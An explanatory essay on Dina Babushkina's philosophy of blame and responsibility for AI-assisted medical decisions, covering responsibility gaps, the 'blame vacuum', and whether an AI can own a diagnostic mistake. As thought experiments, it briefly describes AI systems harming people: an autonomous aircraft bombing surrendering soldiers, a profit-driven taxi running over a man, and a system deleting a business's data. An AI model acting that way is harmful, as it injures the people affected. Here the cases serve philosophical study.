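# Dina Babushkina on blame and responsibility for decisions made with AI

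## What is the problem of responsibility for harm involving AI?

Dina Babushkina is a philosopher at the University of Twente, in the Netherlands, who writes about moral responsibility for decisions made with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems now contribute to medical diagnosis, policing and warfare, and some of their output is wrong. When a wrong output leads to an injury or a death, philosophers disagree about who should be held responsible, and some think nobody can justly be. Much of the debate is about medicine, where a doctor usually decides whether to act on the system's output.

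Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, describe an invented but plausible case. A radiologist suspects from a patient's X-ray that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better diagnostic record classifies it as benign with high confidence. The radiologist has perhaps been wrong in several earlier disagreements with the system, and so defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, treatment comes too late, and the patient dies. Without the system, the radiologist would have kept to the first judgement, which was correct.

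It is hard to say who is responsible for the harm. The radiologist made the final decision, but following the more accurate source seems to be what a careful doctor should do. The hospital bought a tool that errs less often than its staff. The developers built the tool but could not have known it would fail on this patient. Few people would hold the software itself responsible.

### What "responsible" can mean

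Part of the difficulty is that "responsibility" has several meanings. A person or object is causally responsible for a harm if it contributed to it, as a storm is for a flood. The system's output and the radiologist's decision both helped to cause the patient's death, but that alone does not settle whether anyone did wrong. Lang and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility.

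A person is morally blameworthy if they did wrong and have no adequate excuse. A person who is not blameworthy can still be accountable, in the sense of owing an explanation. The patient's family may ask why there was no biopsy, and the radiologist owes them an answer even if the decision was reasonable. Matthias (2004) begins *The responsibility gap* by separating these two senses of responsibility. To judge someone responsible may mean that they should be able to explain the intentions and beliefs behind an action, or that they are a proper target of responses such as resentment and praise. The radiologist can give only part of the explanation. They can truthfully say "I followed the system because of its record", but they do not know why the system returned "benign" for this X-ray.

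Legal liability is a separate matter, because a court can order a hospital or a manufacturer to pay compensation without finding that anyone there deserves blame. The rules also vary by country. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, but notes that where the law identifies no liable party, people can still ask who should morally answer for the damage.

The responses that Matthias mentions are what the British philosopher P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes in his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. They include resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, and people hold one another responsible through them. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, gives the example of a friend who promises to help you move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. When you find out, you resent it. Your resentment conveys that you expected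 better, and it lets the friend apologise and promise to do better next time. If a car crash had kept the friend away, the resentment would probably vanish, because the absence would not show disregard for you.

On Gogoshin's reading of Strawson, a responsible agent is someone who can meet the basic moral demands people make of each other, and is therefore a fitting target of reactive attitudes such as resentment. Philosophers who follow Strawson typically exclude robots from the community of responsible agents, but Gogoshin argues that a robot that could reliably follow moral rules would belong to it.

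### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers accept at least two conditions on moral responsibility. The control condition requires that a person could influence what happened, and the knowledge condition requires that the person knew the relevant facts. Lang and colleagues add that a lack of control or knowledge excuses people only if it is not their own fault. For example, a doctor who never opened a laboratory report cannot use ignorance of its contents as an excuse.

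Ordinary machines fit these conditions well enough. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down a house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, because practically everyone knows how a candle behaves. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, since no user could have expected it. For more complicated devices, the manufacturer specifies in an operating manual how the device will behave, which transfers control, and with it responsibility, to the operator. Occasionally nobody has enough control. A NASA technician steering a Mars vehicle from Earth, in a sandstorm and with a twenty-minute signal delay, may lose it in a hole without anyone being at fault, and society then bears the cost. Such cases predate AI, but Matthias worries that learning machines will make them common.

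The reason lies in how such machines work. An image classifier that a radiologist might use usually contains a deep neural network, a program with many adjustable numerical weights arranged in layers. The network receives an X-ray as a list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, combines the results and passes a new number to the next layer, until the last layer produces one score for each possible label, such as "malignant" or "benign". To set the weights, developers run images with known labels through the network and measure how far the scores are from the correct labels. An algorithm then works backwards through the layers, changing each weight slightly to shrink the difference. The developers repeat this many times, then test the network on images they did not use to set the weights. A final calculation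 turns the scores into percentages, so a new X-ray might yield "85% malignant, 15% benign".

Lang and colleagues discuss a real system of this type, which Google trained on 91,000 mammograms from women in Britain and the United States. Compared with American radiologists, it reduced missed cancers by 9.4% and false alarms by 5.7%. But it missed some cancer that all six radiologists in a test found. A doctor working with such a system therefore has good reason to trust it in general but also to expect that it will sometimes fail where a human would not.

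Opacity threatens the knowledge condition. Older medical programs, known as expert systems, stored their information as explicit rules that a programmer could read and correct. A neural network's information is spread across its weights, and Matthias calls it a black box because people can learn what it contains only by feeding it test cases and watching the results. The radiologist can know the system's error rate and still have no sign that it is wrong about this patient. Matthias thinks such statistical knowledge doesn't help in assigning responsibility, since it guarantees nothing about the single case. That conclusion seems hasty, because a surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in a hundred knows something that bears on whether to operate, even without knowing which patient will die. Knowing an error rate may be enough to make someone responsible for choosing to rely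 on a system, even if it is not enough to make them responsible for the particular failure.

Autonomy threatens the control condition. In this debate, a system is autonomous to the extent that its behaviour depends on more than the instructions its developers wrote. Matthias imagines a lift whose software keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower. One day the lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the company. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the software had changed since the sale. The manufacturer also could not have removed the errors in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

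The radiologist's case is milder than that. Developers set the mammogram network's weights before they tested it, so its behaviour need not change in use as the lift's does, and the radiologist was free to order a biopsy. Most of the problem comes from opacity, because the radiologist controlled the decision but could not tell whether the main reason for it was sound.

### The responsibility gap

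A responsibility gap arises when an AI system contributes to harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for being responsible for it. Matthias, who introduced the term in 2004, argues that it is just to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can sufficiently predict and control it, and that nobody can do this with machines that learn. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with harms for which nobody is responsible under the traditional rules.

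Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, found much the same problem in warfare. Suppose an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits, and if it learns from experience, they could not have foreseen everything it would do. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left their care. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft out, as officers do when they fire artillery that may land off target. But a shell does not select its own target, and the more the aircraft selects its own, the less fair it is to punish the officer. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.

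Sparrow thinks the problem remains even when a human is in charge of the final decision. A fighter pilot may have seconds to act on a display in which AI software has sorted incoming radar signals into friend and foe. If the software has mislabelled an aircraft and the pilot shoots it down, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible. The radiologist is in a similar position, but has an independent opinion about the X-ray and presumably more time.

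Some philosophers deny that there is any gap. Lang and colleagues sort their arguments into two groups, and the first appeals to accepted standards. If a hospital has properly validated a system and deferring to it has become the standard of care, the radiologist did nothing wrong and there is no blame to assign. Alex London, whom they cite, adds that medicine was never very transparent, since experienced doctors often cannot explain how they reach a judgement, and they prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Lang and colleagues reply that the argument from standards assumes what has to be proved, that meeting the standard of care is enough to make an action morally permissible. London's comparison is still a challenge to anyone who demands more transparency from software than from doctors.

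The other group traces responsibility back to a person. Ezio Di Nucci argues that whoever delegates a task keeps responsibility for it, so a hospital that uses software to run a lottery for scarce resources is as responsible for the result as if its staff had thrown darts at a board. Lang and colleagues accept this for the lottery, where people have already decided what to do and the software carries it out. The radiologist, however, was still weighing one judgement against another to reach a decision.

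Lang and colleagues think it unreasonable to demand that the radiologist order the biopsy just in case, or ask a colleague, when the radiologist knows that the system is more accurate and cannot find out why it disagrees. They add that a second doctor may share the first one's biases. Their argument is stronger against asking a colleague than against ordering the biopsy, which examines the tumour itself and would have supplied evidence that neither the radiologist nor the software had. However, ordering a biopsy at every disagreement would put many healthy patients through a needless procedure. Lang and colleagues do not hold that a responsibility gap clears everyone. The radiologist may still bear ordinary responsibility for whatever was within a radiologist's knowledge and control, and the gap is what remains after that.

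### Babushkina's approach

Babushkina is an assistant professor in philosophy of technology and society at the University of Twente and holds two doctorates. One is in the history of philosophy, with a focus on idealism and existentialism, and the other is in ethics, with a focus on moral psychology and normative ethics. According to *Dina Babushkina*, a profile page from 4TU, the Dutch federation of technical universities, Babushkina previously worked in the RADAR research group at the University of Helsinki, on a project about responsible AI in health care. Babushkina calls one core element of this work "ethics-through-epistemology", epistemology being the theory of knowledge. According to Babushkina's Twente staff page, solving ethical problems with AI requires understanding how AI transforms information and how its results relate to knowledge. In the radiologist's case, this means asking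 what a result of "benign" gave the radiologist reason to believe before asking who is to blame for acting on it.

Four papers set out the position. The earliest, *Robots to Blame?* (2020), is a conference paper by Babushkina on whether blaming social robots is rational or morally acceptable. In 2022 Babushkina and Athanasios Votsis published a study of how doctors should interpret the percentages that a diagnostic neural network returns. Babushkina's *Are we justified attributing a mistake in diagnosis to an AI diagnostic system?* (2023) concerns whether a misdiagnosis can be the system's own mistake, as opposed to an error in its output. The most recent, *AI, decisions, and the reasons to believe* (2025), is about what a responsible person does while still deciding, and appeared in the first volume of the journal *Philosophy of AI*.

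In the 2025 paper, Babushkina places the responsibility gap within a wider debate about imputability, or whether a wrong can justifiably be ascribed to a given agent. Accountability, liability and blameworthiness all presuppose imputability. The debate also includes Babushkina's notion of a blame vacuum, in which an AI system is cast as the offender but cannot be an appropriate object of blame.

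## Can a robot or an AI system be blamed?

People sometimes blame software when it contributes to a harm. Babushkina opposes this in *Robots to Blame?*, which is about social robots, those built to interact with people. Such robots are taking over roles that only persons used to fill, and Babushkina wants to preserve the moral practices that people have good reason to keep. In the abstract, Babushkina claims that blaming a robot fails the rational constraints on blame and on related attitudes and practices, such as resentment, forgiveness and punishment. Babushkina also claims that blaming a robot is morally wrong "by itself".

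Each thesis could be true without the other. Someone who swears at a chair after walking into it is irrational but does nothing immoral. Someone who humiliates a colleague over a small lapse may have a fitting target for blame and still act wrongly. The moral thesis is more ambitious, because "by itself" implies that blaming a robot would be wrong even if doing so harmed nobody and let no guilty person escape. The abstract does not name the rational constraints or explain what makes the blame wrong.

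In *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, Fabio Tollon defends a claim close to the thesis about rationality. Anger at a car for breaking down is plainly unfitting, and Tollon asks whether the same is true of anger at AI systems. Strawson contrasted the reactive attitudes with an "objective attitude", which people take towards someone they may manage or treat but do not hold responsible. Tollon argues that the objective attitude is the appropriate one to take towards AI, and that AI systems therefore do not undermine how people ascribe responsibility.

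Support for the moral thesis is harder to find. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, point out that a robot in a role linked to a particular social group can reinforce stereotypes about how members of that group behave or should behave. Blaming such a robot might affect how people treat the group. But the blame would then be wrong because of its effects, not in itself.

### Offloading and the blame vacuum

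Babushkina's 2023 paper on diagnosis gives a different reason for concern, which involves the people around the machine. Offloading responsibility means treating an AI system as answerable for harm and so hiding the person who should answer for it. The system becomes what Babushkina calls a "moral substitute", an object of blame that has done no wrong. People then blame the system without justification and fail to blame the person who deserves it.

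Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, recalls an apparent example from Stanford Medical Center in 2020. Some administrators and remote workers were on the priority list for COVID-19 vaccines, but only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians received doses. The hospital's leaders apologised and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms", and some of the protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". Presumably, though, people at the hospital had chosen to use the algorithm and follow its list.

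According to Babushkina, offloading is likely when doctors rely on software without checking where it applies or without understanding what its output means. Automation adds to the risk because professionals who have little part in a decision also feel little responsibility for it. Babushkina expects that a doctor who believes the algorithm knows best may disown the decision even when the system's official role is to assist, so distinguishing AI that assists doctors from AI that replaces them might help only partly. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) describes how people who treat AI as an expert may likewise be tempted to excuse a harmful outcome by saying that "the system decided".

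Babushkina is concerned here less with punishment than with what else a responsible person does about harm, such as preventing it, repairing the damage and acknowledging the wrong. Blaming a diagnostic network achieves none of these. Developers can retrain the network, but they will do so only if someone sees that as their job.

Babushkina argues that offloading leads to a blame vacuum if people are not justified in attributing a misdiagnosis to the AI system. Suppose, in the radiologist's case, the manufacturer had warned the hospital that the system was unreliable for that type of tumour, and the hospital had not passed the warning on. If everyone then said that the AI had missed the cancer, there would be a blame vacuum but no responsibility gap, because the hospital had the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. The original case may involve a responsibility gap, but it involves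 a blame vacuum only if someone accuses the AI.

This contrast is an inference from the two definitions, but it affects how to respond. A responsibility gap may require new rules about who must answer for harm that was nobody's fault. In a blame vacuum, the person who should answer may already exist, so an investigation is needed. The two can also occur together, if people find no human culprit and blame the machine.

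### What blaming an AI system could achieve

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) defend the opposite view. They ask what blame does for people, and whether blaming an AI system would still do enough of the same things. They consider only systems that represent their surroundings, have goals, and act on both. A self-driving car might qualify, but the network that reads mammograms probably would not, since it only returns scores.

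They set aside retribution, the idea that blame gives the guilty what they deserve. They doubt both that harming the guilty is good in itself and that blame can harm an AI system, which plausibly has no painful experiences.

The five remaining functions of blame are changing behaviour, starting moral conversations, protesting, signalling one's values and managing relationships. Blame could change a system's behaviour if a human supervisor reviewed the complaints and reprogrammed it, or if the system learned from a large database of blaming responses. In one respect, this might work better than blaming people, who often respond by blaming someone else.

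The other functions depend less on the machine. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly above the safety of pedestrians. Nobody can discuss these priorities with the car, but people can still have worthwhile conversations about them, as they do about the wrongs of long-dead slaveholders. Pedestrians who blame the car are protesting, as people do against a dictator who will never hear about it. They also signal to bystanders that they care about safety, and to any victim that they are on the victim's side.

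Managing relationships is the least obvious function. The philosopher Tim Scanlon holds that blaming someone means recognizing that they have damaged a relationship and changing one's attitude accordingly. For example, donors who learn that a charity has misused their money may give less for a while. Altehenger and Menges think users do something similar when they stop relying on an AI system that plans a household's staffing because it has started to neglect the task.

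They conclude that people have a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh.

### Useful or fitting?

A response can be useful without being fitting, just as a bribe can give someone a reason to admire a tyrant without making the tyrant admirable. The five functions show at most that blaming AI would be worthwhile, but Babushkina's thesis about rational constraints is about whether AI is the right kind of target for blame.

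Altehenger and Menges accept that blame is fully appropriate only when its target is blameworthy, and they do not try to settle whether AI systems can be. They argue that a main reason for not blaming the innocent is that blame hurts them, and that this reason does not apply to an AI system if blame cannot hurt it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that blaming a robot is unfair to the robot, but it does not show that the blame is fitting.

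Blaming a machine may not even be useful, because blame can serve several of its functions without targeting the machine. Pedestrians can protest against the car's priorities by blaming the company that set them and can change them. Users who stop relying on a bad planning system are treating it much as they would a faulty dishwasher, and few people would call that blame.

Altehenger and Menges also consider the objection that blaming AI distracts attention from the real culprit, which is close to Babushkina's worry about offloading. They agree that the worry is valid and may sometimes outweigh the reason to blame the machine. But they reply that sometimes the culprit is out of reach while a victim needs support at once, and that in other cases no human is blameworthy, so there is no culprit to distract attention from. However, people often cannot tell in advance whether anyone was at fault,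 and if they start by blaming the machine, they may never find out.

In a later paper, *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, the two philosophers and a colleague (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte 2024) concede that it is unfitting to blame a target that is not blameworthy. They then compare two taxi drivers. Travis, a human, sees a man lying in a dark, narrow lane and runs him over, because stopping would cost money and nobody is watching. Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is to maximise profit, does the same in the same situation. Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations, and they argue that the same is true of Tesber.

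The argument relies on Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory of blame. On this theory, an agent is blameworthy if its behaviour is explained by an intrinsic desire for what is wrong or bad, or by the lack of an intrinsic desire for what is right or good. To desire something intrinsically is to want it for its own sake, which Arpaly and Schroeder hold is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. Software that learns by reinforcement, repeating whatever produced a positive signal, has such a system. If Tesber learns in this way from profit, it desires profit, and its lack of any desire for the good explains why it did not stop.

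The blame that Altehenger and colleagues have in mind is limited to negative evaluation and disapproval, without anger or resentment. It does not imply that Tesber deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation. Babushkina's thesis concerns resentment, forgiveness and punishment, so both positions could be correct. The comparison with Travis is also open to doubt, since people may call him ruthless partly because they assume he could have cared about the man in the lane. Altehenger and colleagues answer a related worry, that Travis might be a psychopath, by noting that many philosophers consider psychopaths blameworthy in this limited sense.

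### How people respond to machines

People may find it hard to disapprove of a machine without also resenting it. In *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* (2026), de Ruiter argues that theory cannot rule out reactive attitudes in practice, because emotions do not follow evidence as beliefs do. The study draws on interviews with eleven people who had an important relationship with an AI companion on Replika or ChatGPT. One of them, Chloe, knew her companion was an algorithm. When it wrote something hurtful, she still asked whether it really saw her that way, and she did not use the button for generating a different response.

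Another, Sabrina, said she was more forgiving when ChatGPT forgot something than when her husband did, because she knew how its design limited its memory. Sabrina was excusing the system. As de Ruiter points out, this is not forgiveness, which requires believing that the other party is guilty of a wrong. Her case fits Babushkina's thesis that forgiveness is inappropriate with robots, while Chloe's shows how hard it can be to bring one's feelings into line with that thesis. The sample of eleven volunteers with strong attachments is too small and selective to show how common either response is.

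In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart tested when people blame machines. They gave 347 participants in the United States a story about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser despite a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater. The simplest version of Jarvis had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "human health". A second version had the concept of human health and could form hypotheses about people's mental states, and a third also had something analogous to emotions. People fell ill in only half of the stories. Each participant read one of the six stories and rated how much blame the robot and the company deserved, from 1 to 7.

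Participants blamed the simplest robot less than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. With the effect of the outcome set aside, the robot's abilities accounted for about 13% of the variation in how much people blamed it (partial eta squared 0.131) and about 35% of the variation in whether they thought it knew of the risk (0.347). Whether anyone fell ill made no significant difference to how much people blamed the robot.

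Kneer and Stuart also conclude that blame shifts away from the company as the robot becomes more sophisticated. Their evidence is weak, because the effect on the company's blame was small (0.017) and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The effect may also have a different explanation, since a company may deserve more blame for leaving the choice of fertiliser to a robot with no concept of human health than for leaving it to a better robot.

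Joo tested whether people blame AI more when they think of it as having a mind. In the first of three studies, 180 people read scenarios based on real incidents, such as software that labelled photos of African Americans as gorillas. They divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmers, the company and the government. On average, they assigned about 8% to the AI, 40% to the programmers and 35% to the company. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived mind was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 points less for the company.

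That study was correlational, so Joo followed it with two experiments. In one, 163 people rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7. Some read a description of the AI as a tall man of 30 who had a dog and enjoyed hiking. These details raised the AI's average rating from 2.36 to 3.03 (Cohen's f² = 0.03, a small effect) but did not significantly change anyone else's. In the other experiment, 101 people again divided 100% among the parties. Describing the AI as a fun-loving guitarist who could make intentional decisions raised its share from 5.8% to 10.2% and lowered the company's from 29.5% to 23.2%. Each difference was about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.35 and −0.34).

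Both differences in the last experiment were significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction. The format also matters because when shares of blame must add up to 100%, more blame for the AI means less for someone else. The company was blamed no less when people could rate each party freely. Joo therefore advises caution about the finding that companies benefit.

None of this refutes Babushkina, whose thesis is about whether people are justified in blaming machines, not whether they do. Many gamblers believe that a run of losses makes a win more likely, but the belief is false however many people hold it. Common practice may matter more for blame than for probability, since philosophers in Strawson's tradition explain responsibility through how people hold one another responsible. But Babushkina aims to defend practices that are rationally justifiable, and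 a practice can be common without being justifiable.

The experiments matter more for the danger of offloading, because a machine can serve as a moral substitute only if people are willing to blame it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens when people who blame an AI system learn that it cannot bear legal fault. They asked 199 mock jurors in the United States to divide fault in cases such as one where an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors could assign fault to the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system, and the system itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other parties.

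One juror first gave the victim 10% of the blame, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. With the AI excluded, the juror raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%. In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on some of its share. Scaling up the remaining shares in proportion would produce some of that shift, but in 26 of 95 responses the victim or the user gained more than scaling would explain. Nguyen and colleagues do not insist that the company should always absorb the AI's share, but their results suggest that persuading people not to blame the AI is not enough to make them blame whoever deployed it. A victim who is assigned part of the fault can lose compensation.

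## Can a wrong diagnosis be the AI system's own mistake?

People who say that an AI system "missed the cancer" seem to attribute a mistake to it. Babushkina argues in *Are we justified attributing a mistake in diagnosis* that this is unjustified. The worry about a blame vacuum depends on this conclusion, because if a system could make its own mistakes, it might be appropriate to accuse it.

Babushkina first assumes that AI systems are tools and argues that tools cannot make mistakes. Babushkina then supposes, for the sake of argument, that they are more than tools, and argues that a wrong diagnosis would still not be their own mistake.

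The paper is mainly about ownership of a mistake, which means attributing a harmful event to an agent whose professional competence obliged them to avoid it. A misdiagnosis is a preventable mistake, in Babushkina's sense, if any properly trained professional could reasonably have been expected to make the correct diagnosis. Some misdiagnoses are not mistakes. BMJ's *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021) gives the example of the first Covid-19 patients, whose doctors did not yet have any knowledge of the disease to misapply.

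### Errors and mistakes

An error is a difference between the actual result and the correct or expected one. A thermometer that reads 39°C when the patient's temperature is 37°C produces an error. A mistake is a failure that comes from an agent's own beliefs or reasoning, and Babushkina sets three conditions for attributing a mistake.

To make a mistake, an agent must aim at a correct judgement and fail. In Babushkina's example, a man believes that an acquaintance stole his wallet, but he left it at home. He is mistaken because he sincerely holds this belief. If he knew where the wallet was, he would be lying, and if he did not care, he would be bullshitting or trying to manipulate someone. Calling him mistaken also has a practical use, since someone who knows the facts can point them out, and he can then drop the accusation.

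The agent must also be able to leave the path that guarantees the correct result. Babushkina compares an agent who cannot do this to a hamster in a wheel, which cannot turn left or right. Such an agent would always be right, so a wrong result must come from something else, such as a third party changing the conditions.

Finally, the agent must have been free to do something other than what was set in advance. Suppose a hypnotist planted the man's belief about the wallet, and the man neither knows this nor can prevent it. The failure comes from his own mind, but Babushkina excuses him because he had no control over it.

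Babushkina holds that tools meet none of these conditions. A tool has no beliefs, so it does not aim at the truth. It also cannot depart from its function, and people value good tools partly because they are predictable. Tools therefore err without making mistakes, although their errors can lead the people who rely on them to make mistakes. Babushkina suggests looking for the cause of an error in how someone used or made the tool. For example, a hospital may have used a network on patients unlike those in its training images, or the programmers may have skipped proper validation. A misdiagnosis based on such a network resembles one based on a bad laboratory test, except that the network is harder to understand and can repeat its error on an enormous scale.

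However, the hamster comparison fits neural networks poorly. A network that reads mammograms follows a path that usually, but not always, leads to the correct result, so it will miss some cancers even if its developers validated it well and the hospital uses it as intended. The radiologist who deferred to the system may have encountered such a failure. If so, we can't conclude that a human made a mistake just by denying that the AI did.

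### Does the argument excuse people too?

Most people would probably say that the hypnotised man is mistaken about his wallet but not to blame for it. This suggests that blame requires the liberty to deviate, but being mistaken does not. If so, a machine could lack this liberty and still make mistakes, so the argument about tools has to rest on the claim that they don't aim at the truth.

Babushkina's condition also raises a worry about people who follow fixed rules or habits. Suppose a hospital forbids its nurses to override a triage protocol, and the protocol sends a sick patient home. The condition gives a sensible result here, because the fault seems to lie with the protocol and whoever imposed it. Habits are harder for the condition to handle. A doctor who has settled on the first plausible diagnosis for twenty years may be no more able to resist doing so on a busy night than the hypnotised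 man is to doubt his belief, yet settling on the first plausible diagnosis is a standard example of a diagnostic mistake.

Babushkina could reply that the doctor had many chances to notice the habit and correct it, and that competence requires doing so. This is plausible, but it treats the liberty to deviate as the ability to notice and correct one's own reasoning, which some machines might have. If liberty means something stronger, such as freedom from whatever caused one's reasoning, human doctors may not have it either.

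### Π and Ω

In the second part of the argument, Babushkina says that anyone who thinks AI systems are more than tools must explain what this further role is, and show that a system's calculations could replace diagnosis without losing anything important. Babushkina tests the replacement with a thought experiment about a patient, T, who has fatigue, chest pain and difficulty breathing. T can travel between two worlds and sees a diagnostician in each, Π (pi) and Ω (omega).

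Π is a human who has modified her brain to perform exactly the computations of an image-classifying deep neural network. She is a person, so pointing out that machines have no minds doesn't settle whether the misdiagnosis is her own mistake.

Π receives an X-ray of T's lungs, but does not know that it is an X-ray or that it shows lungs. To her it is a record of colour intensity at each point. She also has a set of patterns with labels such as "condition x". A labeller, Λ (lambda), sorted the original images under these labels but has not told Π the criteria. A technician, K, then used the images to make a comparison filter, which picks out the features K calculated to be typical of each group. Λ's work corresponds to labelling a network's training data, and K's to training the network.

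Π measures the image piece by piece, averages the values over larger areas in a prescribed way, and applies the filter. She reports that T's image is 10% similar to the pattern for condition x, 40% to the pattern for y and 50% to the pattern for w. Suppose that T does not have condition w. Babushkina asks what Π was doing, because what counts as failing depends on what would have counted as succeeding. Π's task is pattern recognition, which can mean three things:

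- **Finding any similarity at all.** Π cannot fail at this, because everything resembles everything else at some level of abstraction. AI art exploits this when it reads Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* into a photograph of a city.
- **Matching an image to a pattern fixed in advance.** This can go wrong, for example if the filter responds to the background of the X-ray instead of the lungs. But Π can neither inspect nor adjust the filter, so the problem lies in the filter or the reference images, and the mistake is not hers.
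- **Solving a problem, such as T's question "What is wrong with me?"** This requires thinking of possible explanations, deciding which to pursue and testing them. Π does none of this. She did not fail to answer T's question, because she never tried to answer it.

K calibrates the filter, just as developers set a network's weights. Babushkina concedes that if Π calibrated it herself, people might be justified in attributing a failed match to her, unless the cause was outside her control, such as wrong labels or a set of images that included nobody like T. To attribute a mistake to an AI system in this way, someone would still have to show that it was more than a tool.

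The concession raises the question of whether training is the developers' work or the system's own. If it is the work of the developers who run the algorithm, a real network is like the original Π. If the system's learning counts as its own activity, the network is more like the Π who made her filter. Even then, her mistake would be about matching an image, not about what is wrong with T.

Ω follows the best practice in the medical literature. She asks T about his symptoms, past illnesses, family and work. She also checks for problems in seemingly unrelated parts of the body, because chest pain may suggest a problem in one organ when the disease is in another. She examines T, forms a hypothesis, orders tests and interprets the results in light of what T has told her. She can consult a colleague or change her mind. If she overlooks a relevant symptom, she has failed at the task she took on,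 and the failure may be her own mistake.

If Π's procedure replaced Ω's, T would learn only how closely his lungs match the patterns of a few preselected conditions. Unusual cases that fit none of these patterns might go undiagnosed. The procedure might also leave out T's priorities, for instance if he cares about living with a chronic illness and the system checks only for immediate threats to life. Babushkina concludes that the AI's output is not a diagnosis, but she does not conclude that hospitals should exclude AI from diagnosis.

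This argument is persuasive about image classifiers, but it does not fully explain why their failures are not mistakes. Many radiologists read scans of patients they never meet, and do not try to answer a patient's whole question either. If one of them overlooks an obvious tumour, that is still a mistake. The difference between such a radiologist and Π must therefore be that the radiologist understands what the image shows and can question a first impression.

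### Diagnostic AI that takes histories and orders tests

Babushkina's paper first appeared online in August 2022. Since then, researchers have built systems that carry out much of Ω's procedure.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. Each begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The diagnostician then asks questions and orders tests, and a language model with access to the case file reveals only what the diagnostician requests. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who ranks the hypotheses and another who looks for evidence against the leading hypothesis.

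Using OpenAI's o3 model, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, or 85.5% in its most accurate configuration, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists who could not use search engines or other outside resources, and none of the patients was healthy, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary practice. But the system adjusted its approach in response to evidence. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 settled on antibiotic toxicity and ordered a brain scan. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted swallowing it, and a test for toxic alcohols confirmed it.

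In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients chatted by text with Google's AMIE before an urgent-care appointment in Boston. AMIE bases its questions on its current hypotheses and the gaps in its information, then summarises the case so that the patient can correct it. Among the 98 patients who attended their appointments, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Doctors who did not know which lists came from AMIE rated its lists about as highly as the clinicians' own. AMIE could not examine patients or see their health records.

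A later version partly removes the first of these limits by guiding patients through physical examinations on a video call. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, compared it with ten primary care doctors on 100 scenarios played by actors. Its first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases, against 77% for the doctors, and evaluators also rated it higher at guiding examinations (72% against 39%). Months earlier, an AI system in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) had scored lower than doctors on differential diagnosis (73% against 84%). The new version still failed to detect when a patient moved the wrong knee, and in separate automated tests it scored 3% on recognising nystagmus, an involuntary movement of the eyes.

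Other systems work from hospital records. MIRA, which TU Dresden (2026) announced in June, questions a simulated patient, orders tests and plans treatment. Referees noted in the *Peer Review File* for the first version, however, that its "physical examination" retrieved findings from the record, that the simulated patient could only repeat a documented history, and that the researchers had removed ambiguous cases.

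Decision2Care is especially relevant to liberty. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it on the records of 546 emergency admissions, and it diagnosed 86.5% correctly. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every option, and a controller follows fixed rules: it carries out the most probable action and orders a test if the test's probability reaches 0.5. One patient had pain in the upper abdomen after surgery to remove the gallbladder. From the history alone, the system still gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, and only 0.05 to a blood clot in the lungs. After a chest scan, it raised the probability of a clot, the correct diagnosis, to 0.96.

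Decision2Care revises its conclusions but always follows its procedure. It has some liberty to deviate if that means being able to abandon a hypothesis when the evidence goes against it, but none if it means being able to set aside its rules for weighing evidence. It is unclear how often doctors set aside theirs.

### Failures that resemble human ones

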